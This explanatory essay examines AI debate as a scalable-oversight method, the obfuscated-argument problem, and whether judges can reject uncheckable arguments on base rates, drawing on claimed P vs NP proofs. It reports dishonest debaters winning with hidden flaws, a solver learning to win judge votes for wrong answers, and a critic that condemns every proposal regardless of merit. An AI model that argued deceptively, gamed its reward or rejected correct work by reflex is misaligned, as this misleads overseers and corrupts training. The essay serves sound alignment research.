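# Can judges in AI debate reject arguments they cannot check because most such arguments are wrong?

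## AI debate and the arguments a judge cannot check

AI debate is a proposed method of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI system. The judge picks a winner, and the verdict is used as the training reward, so training makes the winner's behavior more likely in future debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have since developed it further.

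Debate is meant to help people grade work they cannot check themselves. Developers can train a system to solve equations by comparing its results with an answer key, or to program by testing the code it writes. A research paper has no answer key, and a grader who cannot follow the work will reward whatever looks right. In a debate, the grader has the help of an opponent who is as capable as the author and has a strong incentive to find the mistake.

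Even with the debaters' help, a judge sometimes faces an argument that is too long or difficult to verify and in which nobody has shown an error. Such an *unchecked argument* may still be correct. Mathematicians face the same problem when strangers send them proofs of famous conjectures. They usually dismiss these proofs without finding the mistake, because nearly all such proofs have turned out to be wrong. Whether a debate judge can do the same depends on what debate needs from its judge, and on a failure that researchers ran into when they first had people play the debate game.

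### From a long argument to one checkable step

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a debater that trains long enough against an equal should learn to win by being honest.

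The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a choice of holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither debater needs to list every relevant consideration, such as the beaches or the time of year. Each picks the reply most damaging to the other side, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. If both debaters are strong, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

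When an argument is a long chain of reasoning, the debate becomes a search for the faulty step. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a count of primes in *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and since the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. It claims five primes up to 10. The honest debater knows that there are four and objects to that count. The dishonest debater splits the range again and claims two primes from 6 to 10. The judge now has only five numbers to check, and only 7 is prime. This method saves the judge more work on larger problems. For a count of the primes up to a billion, about thirty halvings would leave the judge a single number to check.

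Irving and colleagues imagine applying the same procedure to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns a single inference that the judge can follow without understanding the rest of the proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which one system writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one step in a trace through that function, then to the behaviour of a library that the step calls. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the production machines run, which a person can look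 up.

A mathematical result supports the hope. Suppose the judge can only carry out computations whose running time grows modestly (polynomially) with the size of the question. Alone, such a judge can settle the class of problems called P. Irving and colleagues proved that with two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think PSPACE is far larger than P. The proof requires perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always knows which half of a false claim is false.

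A single verdict is good evidence only if the losing side argued well, so what thousands of verdicts train the debaters to do matters more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote a solution, and the same model, in a second role, criticised it. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left untrained, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win votes for wrong answers. With one, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. The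 researchers limited critics to 150 words because, in earlier trials without a limit, critics won almost every debate through the length of their arguments.

That is a real gain for problems with short solutions. But debate matters most for arguments too long for anyone to read through, and those raise a different kind of difficulty.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because the honest debater can tell which half of the range holds the error. The OpenAI experiments showed how much debate depends on this ability. The team put people in every role and took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. A debater who understood the physics argued honestly for the right answer, another argued for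 a wrong answer by whatever means worked, and a judge who didn't know the physics had to decide which answer was right. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Many of the early failures came from evasion and ambiguous wording, and the team found rules that seemed to help. One rule let a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which did not know which answers would later be convenient. (With human debaters, a teammate had to play the copy.) But another rule counted an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win by making a very large argument with a small flaw, even against an opponent who knew the argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

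Barnes and Christiano (2020) named the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* and reported that they had no fix for it. An *obfuscated argument*, in their sense, leads to a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few of its steps are wrong, but it has too many steps for a random search to find one of the wrong ones. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, not even the one who made the argument, because such arguments can be built without knowing where the flaw will be.

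A person can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails, usually because they have a better argument for the opposite. For example, a physicist may see quickly what the water level will do, using concepts that took years to acquire and that feel trustworthy because they have worked on hundreds of other problems. The opponent then reaches the wrong answer through a long series of small claims about forces and volumes. The physicist can be sure that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument but may be unable to find it, because their own reasoning didn't use those claims. As the honest debater, the physicist can truthfully tell the judge only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

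In the reverse case, an honest debater gives a long, correct argument, and a dishonest opponent claims that it contains a flaw that would take too long to find. The judge again sees a complicated argument that one side vouches for and the other says must contain an error. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If an argument for a false conclusion has a thousand steps and exactly one is wrong, a judge with time to check five at random will find the error in one debate out of 200 on average. In the other 199, the judge sees five correct steps, just as they would if the whole argument were correct.

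Barnes and Christiano looked for another feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments do not reflect how the debater came to believe the conclusion, but honest arguments often don't either, since an expert who reached it by intuition has to construct a longer argument for a lay judge. Obfuscated arguments are also long and *conjunctive*, meaning that the whole argument fails if any one step does, as in a mathematical proof. Honest arguments about the same physics questions were also long and fairly conjunctive.

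### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can multiply two such primes almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product, and widely used encryption depends on this difficulty. However, fast tests can show whether a number is prime without finding any of its factors. So two debaters can both be certain that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, even though neither can name one.

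The honest debater says that the number has such factors. To support this, the debater argues that a certain test classifies the number as composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and the claim that the lemma implies the test is always right about composites.

The dishonest debater says that it has none, and picks a number X such that a factor is about equally likely to lie below or above X. This argument also has two parts: there is no factor below X, and there is no factor above X.

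At least one of those two claims is false. The honest debater knows this but cannot say which one, because a debater who could always tell would be able to factor RSA-2048. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in half and makes the same pair of claims about the halves. After ten halvings, a debater who guesses blindly has about one chance in a thousand of still being in the range that contains a given factor, and it takes about two thousand halvings to narrow the full range to a single number. The dishonest debater can also raise the same objection to the primality proof, saying that one of its two parts must be wrong but that it is too hard to work out which.

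Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would really defeat a debate, because the two arguments look quite different. One is a proof of ordinary length about a well-understood test, while the other amounts to a claim to have searched an astronomically large range and found nothing. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that an error in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find an error is some evidence that the proof is correct, but failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that none exists. A judge could then learn to reject arguments of the dishonest type on sight. In a 2025 comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that, aside from size, the difference is that the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nothing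 comparable for guessing where a factor lies.

The more likely an attack was to find any error in an argument, the more a judge should trust the argument for surviving it. With RSA-2048, the judge can roughly estimate that likelihood. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases where the judge cannot, either because the honest debater does not know how hard an error would be to find, or because the debater knows from long experience but cannot put that knowledge into words. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that an argument looked "a bit fishy", since arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like. Judges in debates usually have no idea either.

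### How good the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they can tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments indistinguishable from honest ones for every physics question they had been studying. They show three such arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In these, no early branch gives a clue about which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without examining every claim.

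The evidence that debaters can do this reliably is mostly the judgement of the people who wrote the arguments. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" it, or established it in a way that ought to convince other people, though she was pessimistic herself. She and her colleagues had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could become good at producing them with practice. The natural test would have been to give the arguments to other experts and see whether they could find the flaws, but the team had not done this systematically.

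Later work has not established how often a capable dishonest debater could produce an obfuscated argument on demand. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, wrote that the experiments since then had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes, in the same discussion, thought it plausible that the general recipe fails and that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics. Researchers in the field still treat the problem as open and serious. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from 2025, lists a solution to it among the things needed before anyone could base a safety argument on debate.

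### Soundness, completeness and the proposal to reject

A debate protocol consists of the rules of the debate and the judge's method of deciding who wins. Theorists want a protocol to have two properties, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines for a debate in which one side defends a claim and the other attacks it. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, its defender can win by arguing honestly and correctly, whatever the attacker does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, an honest attacker can win with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does.

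A judge can be sound by rejecting every claim, which teaches the debaters nothing, or complete by accepting every claim, including the false ones. Obfuscated arguments seem to force a choice between soundness and completeness. Under the 2019 rule, an argument stood unless someone exhibited a flaw. This let long honest arguments win, but it also let obfuscated ones win, so soundness was lost. The obvious remedy is for the judge to reject any argument that might be obfuscated, so that a dishonest defender gains nothing by hiding an error where no one can find it.

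In a 2025 comment thread, Barnes wrote that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, and that the 2020 post never denied that a judge could get soundness by "just ignoring any arguments that are plausibly obfuscated". She said the hard part is telling a certain class of honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, so that the judge doesn't reject both. She offers no proof, but the reasoning is short enough to check. If the judge never rules for an argument that could be obfuscated, no one can win by obfuscating. The drawback is *false rejection*, a verdict against a correct argument.

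The remark holds most clearly when the debaters argue for and against a single claim. When they defend opposing answers, a rule against unchecked arguments can exclude both sides' arguments. If the judge of the RSA-2048 debate could check neither argument, the judge would have to reject both and could not name a winner. If only the honest argument is too long to check, rejecting it lets a false answer win, so the rule reduces soundness as well.

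Even in the one-claim version, the attacker has a new incentive to make every argument look doubtful. Something similar happened in a training run described in the July 2026 post *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. One model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, a second attacked them, and a weaker model judged. The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh general terms, as incomplete or below the standard of a proof, and the judge came to reject more and more correct ones. The proposals nonetheless kept getting more accurate. The researchers suggest that a proposer that will probably lose anyway still does best by offering the best solution it has. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they are weak evidence that training can tolerate false rejections, but they do count against assuming that every false rejection ruins training.

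Any argument too long to check might be obfuscated, so a judge who rejects one on that ground still needs a reason to think it is more likely wrong than right. Mathematicians dismiss a stranger's proof because its *base rate*, the share of such proofs that have turned out to be correct, is close to zero. Under *base-rate rejection*, a debate judge would similarly rule against an unchecked argument because most arguments of its kind have proved wrong.

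Barnes's comments suggest two other possible solutions. Obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, or someone might design a protocol that recognises when the debaters would quickly have found a flaw if there were one. Base-rate rejection requires neither, because the judge does not examine the argument itself and relies instead on how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong.

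## Why mathematicians can dismiss a proof without finding its error

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who wrote a book on the P versus NP problem, receives about one claimed solution a month, and in April 2025 he received seven in two weeks. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. Fortnow wrote in *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he usually replies once and that most of his colleagues ignore such messages. If an unknown author posts a solution to a famous problem online, readers will probably ignore it completely, according to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021).

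This habit comes from experience. *Debunking Proofs* (2009), an earlier post on the same blog, Computational Complexity, describes how the blogger, as a graduate student, read such papers until they found a mistake or, more often, until the text became incomprehensible. By 2009 the blogger no longer visited the websites that hosted them. Debunking takes time, and people tend to argue back when their proofs are debunked.

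### Aaronson's ten signs

In January 2008 several people asked the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a new paper that claimed a fast method for deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. He replied that if he read all such papers he would have no time for anything else. Three commenters said the paper looked good, but its author withdrew the claim after a bug was found. The episode led Aaronson to ask, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, how a reader can decide in ten minutes whether a complicated solution to a famous old problem is worth reading. He ignored the author's identity, because relying on it risks elitism, and used only signs visible in the text.

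Several of Aaronson's signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong concern presentation. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics. They ignore earlier work, spend pages on textbook material or write grandly about philosophical implications. They promise a proof at the start but write "seems to work" by the end. Aaronson guessed that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though it would also have rejected real ones by David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing. It takes a little more reading to spot two other signs, that the authors misunderstand the question or that they go straight into technical details without a new idea.

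The other three are about the mathematics itself, and they can give a reader good reason to think a proof is wrong even if the reader can't locate the error. One is a conflict with a known impossibility result. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on how fast a quantum computer can solve a certain problem, and he later used that theorem to reject papers that claimed to beat the limit, without reading them. If the theorem is right, such a paper contains an error.

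Another sign of an error is that the same argument would also prove something known to be false. The blogger at Computational Complexity once received a reasonably well-written paper arguing that no fast method exists for finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Everything in the paper applied equally to Eulerian cycles, which are round trips that use every link exactly once, but computers can find those quickly. So the argument had to be wrong, and its author accepted this.

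Lastly, the techniques may seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson compares this to a friend in Boston blindfolding you, driving you around for twenty minutes and announcing that you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs and can't immediately disprove the claim, but you are probably in Chinatown. He calls this test the hardest to apply and often the decisive one. Applying it requires knowing how far the problem is from being solved, which a person learns by working in the field.

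A debater who can't find the error in an obfuscated argument might sometimes use the second of these objections. If the same reasoning would prove something the judge knows is false, the judge can reject it without finding the bad step. But the reasoning has to be general enough to apply to another case, and a thousand small claims about the forces on one iceberg may not be.

### Two claimed proofs that P ≠ NP

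In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a 103-page manuscript that claimed to prove P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, so the conclusion gave no reason to doubt the proof. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Deolalikar a respected researcher, but in *P ≠ NP?* (2010) he still bet that the proof was flawed, before he had seen any independent verification or refutation.

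In *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own to the Clay prize if Deolalikar won it for his claimed proof that P ≠ NP. Aaronson was on holiday and had not studied the manuscript in detail, though he could see that it was well written and discussed the difficulties of the problem competently. He explained that he had not pinpointed a flaw, but that long experience with competent, unsuccessful attempts let him predict that this one would fail too. He stood to lose a great deal of money if he was wrong and gain none if he was right. In a later post, *The ethics of scientific betting*, he set an expiry date of January 1, 2019 and declined to make the same offer to anyone else who might prove P ≠ NP.

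Other people read Deolalikar's proof, and the main problem they found was that it seemed to prove too much. The proof concerned satisfiability problems, which MIT News compared to finding a party guest list that meets a set of conditions about who comes. When each condition offers three ways of meeting it, such as "Alice comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away", the problem is called 3SAT, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. When there are only two ways, it is called 2SAT, and computers can solve it quickly. Deolalikar reasoned from the statistical structure of the solutions, but some easy problems have a very similar structure, so his reasoning seemed to show that they were hard too. Within days, the logician and computer scientist Neil Immerman had also found critical flaws in the part that used mathematical logic.

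In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson then set out what had made him suspicious. He was fairly sure that every attempted proof of P ≠ NP he had seen failed the 2SAT test. He had also guessed correctly, though by his own account with little understanding, that the mistake would involve descriptive complexity, a branch of logic in which small changes of encoding can have large effects. He thought that many complexity theorists, perhaps most, had reached the same verdict just as quickly but had been too cautious to announce it.

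Seven years later Norbert Blum, an important contributor to the field, released another claimed proof of P ≠ NP. When people again asked Aaronson for his opinion, he replied that he would bet another $200,000, except that the first bet had failed to stop people asking. He said they could come back and call him a closed-minded fool if nobody had refuted the proof by the end of the week. By about Friday, experts agreed that it was irreparably flawed. Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, describes the experts' reaction to such claims as "oh boy, not another one". He adds that this reaction "doesn't mean that you know the error, or even that there is an error", only that you know the history.

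Mathematicians knew that Blum's proof contained a mistake before they knew where it was. In the 1980s researchers had shown that certain problems require enormous circuits if only AND and OR gates are allowed. Blum claimed to extend their methods to circuits that also contain NOT gates, which would imply P ≠ NP. But the old methods also prove that a function constructed by Éva Tardos needs enormous circuits of AND and OR gates, even though a fairly small circuit with NOT gates can compute it. Blum's proof, if it worked, would also show that no such small circuit exists. He had dealt with an older counterexample of this kind but not with hers. An anonymous commenter on a question-and-answer site later found the error in the proof of his Theorem 6, and several experts confirmed it.

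Aaronson thought it safe to bet 10,000 to 1 that no minor change to the 1980s methods would settle P versus NP. A history of failures can't by itself support such odds, but he also understood why those methods had worked on restricted circuits and why that reason would not carry over to ordinary ones. A judge who knows only the history should be much less sure.

### How often such proofs turn out to be right

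In June 2011 the German mathematician Gerhard Opfer announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling and adding one to odd ones. In response, *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), a post on the experimental mathematics blog experimentalmath.info, proposed that readers who have not yet seen a paper presume that a big claim from an unlikely source has "at best a 5% chance" of holding up. If the paper also shows some of Aaronson's signs, or others such as having few references or thanking no real expert, the post advises readers to assume that it is wrong until someone proves it right.

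The bloggers presume the 5% figure and give no count to support it. They also name a real breakthrough that was announced in a similar way, the fast test for prime numbers that three researchers in Kanpur, India, released in 2002. Aaronson says the same paper somehow crossed his plausibility threshold. He saw a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody might have thought of it before.

The mathematician Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of papers on whether P equals NP. It had 43 entries by November 2008, when Schneier (2008), in *P = NP?*, advised readers to ignore such papers. The last version of Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* (2016) has 116 numbered entries, a few of which don't claim a full solution. Wikipedia's article *P versus NP* divides them into 61 proofs that P equals NP, 49 that it does not, and six others, such as proofs that nobody can settle the question. Whether or not P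 equals NP, at least 49 of the papers must therefore be wrong.

Woeginger writes that experts have thoroughly verified and accepted only one paper on the page. Mihalis Yannakakis wrote it in 1988 to show that an approach Ted Swart had used to claim P = NP could never work. A blogger at Computational Complexity (2015) asked readers for any claimed solution that had contained something of value, and could offer only Swart's as a partial example, because it had led to Yannakakis's theorem. So the field seems to have lost very little by ignoring these papers.

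However, the absence of successes is weaker evidence than it looks, because P versus NP is still open and a list of attempts on an open problem can't contain an accepted solution. A list of attempts to prove any famous theorem would also show only failures if it stopped the year before the first correct proof.

### Two correct proofs that met with doubt

The Bieberbach conjecture, from 1916, limits the size of the coefficients in the infinite series that describe certain functions. By 1972 mathematicians had proved it up to the sixth coefficient, and in 1984 Louis de Branges proved it for all of them. According to Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984), earlier false proofs had led people to expect a subtle error in this one too. Koepf (2007) recalls in *Bieberbach's conjecture, the de Branges and Weinstein functions and the Askey-Gasper inequality*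 that some experts were trying to disprove the conjecture at the time.

But people still read de Branges's proof. He already had a research visit to Leningrad planned, and a seminar there included I. M. Milin, whose stronger conjecture de Branges had also proved. In *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, de Branges recounts that a member of the seminar spent the three weeks before his arrival presenting one of his earlier papers to the group. They then went through the proof in five sessions that ran late into the evening and, to their surprise, became convinced. The low base rate had made them sceptical, and the delay lasted only months.

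Kurt Heegner waited much longer. He had worked in electronics for years before turning to mathematics, and he remained an outsider. In 1952, at 58, he published a solution to a problem of Gauss about the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions. The problem asks in which of these systems whole numbers still factor in only one way. Mathematicians had long known a short list of them, and Heegner claimed to prove that the list was complete. The 1954 reviewer complained that he could not understand several passages, and the belief spread that the proof had a gap.

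Harold Stark solved the problem in 1966 with a proof that left no doubt, and he already suspected that Heegner's proof was sound. In *Heegner Points*, Birch (2004) recalls that people had told him Heegner was wrong. When Birch read the paper in 1966, it seemed to him to follow from results in an old textbook, Weber's *Algebra*. By the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner, who had died in 1965, was right.

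The journal that had published the puzzled review of Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* asked S. J. Patterson for a second one nearly sixty years later. In his 2011 review, Patterson partly defends Heegner's critics. The paper was terse, its vocabulary was antiquated, and the older theory it used contained mistakes, so readers had reason to wonder whether they could rely on it. But the original reviewers had made no great effort to follow the argument, and Patterson thinks leading German mathematicians might have tried harder if Heegner had been an established figure. Aaronson warns against judging by credentials for this kind of reason. By neglecting the paper, mathematicians also missed the beginnings of a valuable new method in its work on the areas of right-angled triangles, which Birch notes was clearly correct.

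### What makes the practice work

These cases suggest that dismissing a proof unread works well under five conditions. The first is that readers have seen many similar claims and know how they turned out. Fortnow's correspondents mostly make the same few mistakes. They argue that a computer must search through every possibility, show an algorithm that works on a small example, or reinterpret a mathematical question philosophically. Someone who has seen dozens of these can reasonably treat the next one as another of the same kind. Heegner's readers seem to have had fewer such examples. Patterson's history of the problem describes serious work by leading mathematicians, not a large number of failed amateur proofs. Readers doubted Heegner's proof largely because of his style and his position.

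Mathematicians also have to find out eventually whether the proofs they dismissed were correct. Aaronson says the nice thing about mathematics is that they do, so he can learn whether his signs worked. With Blum's paper he found out within a week. With Heegner's it took about fifteen years, and interest in the paper revived only after Stark had solved the problem independently. Until then, a tally of correct and incorrect proofs would have counted Heegner's as incorrect. Leaving correct proofs unread makes the base rate of correct proofs look lower than it is, which then seems to justify leaving more proofs unread.

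A filter becomes less reliable when authors shape their work to pass it. The TeX test works only because many people who write bad proofs don't bother to use TeX, which is free. Under Fortnow's 2025 post, one commenter claimed a proof of P ≠ NP that avoided all the known barriers, had passed a review by ChatGPT-4 and had been verified in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Another reader opened the main file and found that the theorem was named "P_not_equal_NP", but the statement Coq had checked was simply "True". A sceptic who took formal verification as a good sign and did not look at the file would have been fooled. An answer to the 2SAT question is harder to fake, because a convincing one requires some real mathematics.

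Dismissal is also safer when somebody else may still read the paper. Aaronson could ignore Deolalikar's manuscript because others did not. In *Deolalikar's Claim*, Lipton (2011) describes how the readers who helped analyse it ranged from amateurs to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Aaronson thanked them but doubted that they could repeat the effort if claims of that quality arrived several times a year. Heegner, by contrast, depended on a small group of German specialists. If every qualified reader follows the same rule, none of them will read a correct proof from the wrong sort of author.

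Finally, mathematicians who dismiss a proof are usually just deciding not to spend time on it. Aaronson writes that a paper can fail some of his ten tests and still be right, or pass them all and be wrong, and that in the end someone may just have to read it. Declining to read a proof doesn't refute it, and its author can still try to persuade someone else. Aaronson's bet against Deolalikar's proof did concern the truth, but only Aaronson would lose money if he was wrong. In the same post, he says he "would make a terrible trial court judge" because he would be calling for a conviction ten minutes into the proceedings.

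A debate judge is closer to the trial judge than to the blogger, and also lacks the subject knowledge that gave Aaronson most of his confidence. The table compares the two positions, assuming the basic form of debate.

| Condition | Among mathematicians | For a debate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar past claims with known outcomes | Plentiful for P versus NP, apparently scarce for Heegner's problem | Only if someone has gathered comparable arguments and settled them |
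| The truth later comes out | Within a week for Blum, after about fifteen years for Heegner | Yes for practice questions with an answer key, often no for the questions that debate is meant to help with |
| Authors do not tune their work to the filter | Mostly true, with exceptions such as the empty Coq theorem | No, because training rewards debaters for whatever wins |
| Other readers may still check | True for Deolalikar and de Branges, hardly true for Heegner | Only the opponent, who has already failed to show an error, unless developers add further checks |
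| The decision is about attention | Usually, since an unread proof can find another reader | No, the judge must name a winner, and ruling against one debater favours the other |

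## Finding a base rate for a new question

Fortnow and Aaronson know how often strangers' proofs fail because they have seen many of them. A debate judge usually has no such experience with long arguments that a drug is safe or that a program has no security holes, so the designer of the debate has to supply the base rate of wrong arguments. The designer could tally similar past arguments, borrow a general figure for how often experts are wrong, use the debater's track record, or have a sample of such arguments checked thoroughly.

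### One argument in three classes

Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page argument that it has broken a widely used encryption scheme, and the judge can't check it. Suppose also that past records show that 2% of all claims to have broken a well-known scheme were correct. So were 90% of this system's arguments about computer science, and 40% of its arguments longer than thirty pages, on any subject. These figures can all be true at once, and the new argument belongs to all three groups. The judge would reject it, accept it or hesitate, depending on which group they looked up.

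Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a base rate comes. The problem is best known as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide action has its own version. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view the encryption argument has no single probability of being correct, only one given that it claims to break a famous scheme, another given which system wrote it, and so on. Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem of deciding which of these probabilities to act on.

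A traditional rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to take the base rate from the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Here the narrowest useful class would be long arguments by this system that claim to break a famous encryption scheme, but there may be only three of those. Narrowing the class usually makes it more relevant but always leaves fewer cases, and there is no formula for where to stop.

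The reference class problem becomes easier when a forecaster makes many predictions at once. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can then limit the problem, although they can't solve it for an individual case. With thousands of settled arguments, a designer can compare the judge's estimates with the results in each class and in the overlaps between classes, then correct the estimates that are off. That may be good enough for training, where thousands of verdicts shape the debaters and a few bad ones matter little, but it helps much less when someone needs a single answer about a particular drug.

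### How often experts are wrong

If nobody has counted similar arguments, a designer might start from the rate at which careful people make mistakes in general. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, collected such figures while asking how far to trust a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Such a report really gives the chance of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

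P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

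A debate judge can use the same formula, with X as the answer a debater defends. The formula separates the share of arguments that are flawed from the share of answers that are false. These are easy to confuse, but they can differ because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

The error rates that Ord and colleagues found vary widely. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in a thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that is a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday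 use found error rates of around 88%.

Most of these figures would lead a judge to accept unchecked arguments, because professional work is usually right or close enough. The spreadsheet figures are the exception, but a spreadsheet can contain an error and still give a usable total.

A long argument can be likely to fail even if each step is very likely to be right. Ord and colleagues think that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. If an argument has a thousand such steps, fails if any one is wrong, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance of being correct. With three thousand steps, the chance falls to about 5%. So a designer could estimate that few long arguments of this kind are correct without having seen any. But the estimate depends heavily on the error rate per step. A debater that makes one mistake in a million steps would get a thousand-step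 argument right 99.9% of the time.

Ord and colleagues also set aside deliberate fraud. Nurses and scientists are mostly trying to get the right answer, but a dishonest debater needs only one false step that nobody will find. We can learn little from error rates for honest work about how often a debater will include such a step.

Their paper is more useful for how it divides an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory, and calculations. In the puzzle about the melting ice cube, the theory is that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the model might ignore the weight of the air in the bubble, and the calculations concern volumes. A judge who knows that the theory is sound can concentrate on the model and the calculations, for which error rates may be easier to find. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps. If each argument has a one-in-ten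 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a hundred. However, two arguments from the same debater may share a mistake.

### The debater's track record

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, a problem very similar to the judge's. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

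*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a critique of this approach, points out that a novice can assess either the question or the people. Goldman and his successors have the novice assess the people, because a novice can't match the advantage that training gives experts on the question. Debate was supposed to make the question itself accessible to the judge, but a judge who turns to track records is assessing the people again.

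Some of Goldman's evidence for deciding which expert to trust is of little use in a debate. Bias can discredit an expert when only one side has a motive to mislead, but in a debate both sides want to win. A novice also has some reason to trust an expert who answers every objection over one who can't, even without following the details. But an obfuscated argument does well on this test, because the opponent can't show what is wrong with it.

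Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they all think alike. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees in both cases, so a thousand such followers add no evidence that the guru is right. Likewise, asking ten copies of a debater whether its argument is correct gives a judge no extra evidence if all ten would make the same mistake.

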